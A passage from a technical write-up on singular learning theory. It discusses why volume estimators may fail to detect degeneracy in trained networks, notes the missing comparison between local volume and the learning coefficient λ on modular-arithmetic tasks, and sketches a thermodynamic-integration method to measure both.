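The same weakness affects how well the estimator can measure degeneracy. In Pythia, and in ConvNeXt over a range of small cutoffs, the estimated volume shrank in proportion to ε^(d/2), as it would for a bowl with no flat directions. Estimates of the local learning coefficient are normally far below d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this difference arises because KL divergence is less degenerate than the training loss, or because the initialization distribution limits the contribution of flat directions.

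The estimator could also produce this slope when the network is degenerate. Suppose the cost is the sum of the squares of 100 weights, and another 900 weights have no effect. The true volume shrinks as ε^50. But almost every random direction has about a tenth of its squared length in the 100 weights that matter, so the distance to the cutoff is about √(10ε), and the estimate shrinks as ε^500. The observed slope is therefore not good evidence that trained networks lack degeneracy.

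### The missing comparison with λ

A search found no study that measures both local volume and the local learning coefficient, λ, on the same networks. Modular arithmetic would be a good task for such a study. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* applies learning coefficients to networks trained on it, and Vaintrob reported that estimates of λ tracked the description length of what such networks had learned. If that relationship holds, λ should be lower for a network that has learned the rule than for one that has memorized the examples, even though Fan and colleagues found less volume around the network that generalized. The two measures may rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders, but these results come from different networks and different estimators.

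Scherlis and Belrose mention a method that could supply both numbers. Let C be the cost, and let ⟨C⟩_t be its average over weights sampled with probability proportional to q(w)e^(−tC). Then

ln ∫ e^(−TC) q(w) dw = −∫₀ᵀ ⟨C⟩_t dt

The left side is roughly the log of the volume with cost below 1/T, and t⟨C⟩_t is the usual estimate of λ at the scale 1/t. Running the sampler at several values of t would therefore give the slope at each scale, and adding up the slopes across scales would give the volume. This would be much slower than measuring distances in random directions, and the sampler would have to stay near the trained network without missing parts of its basin.
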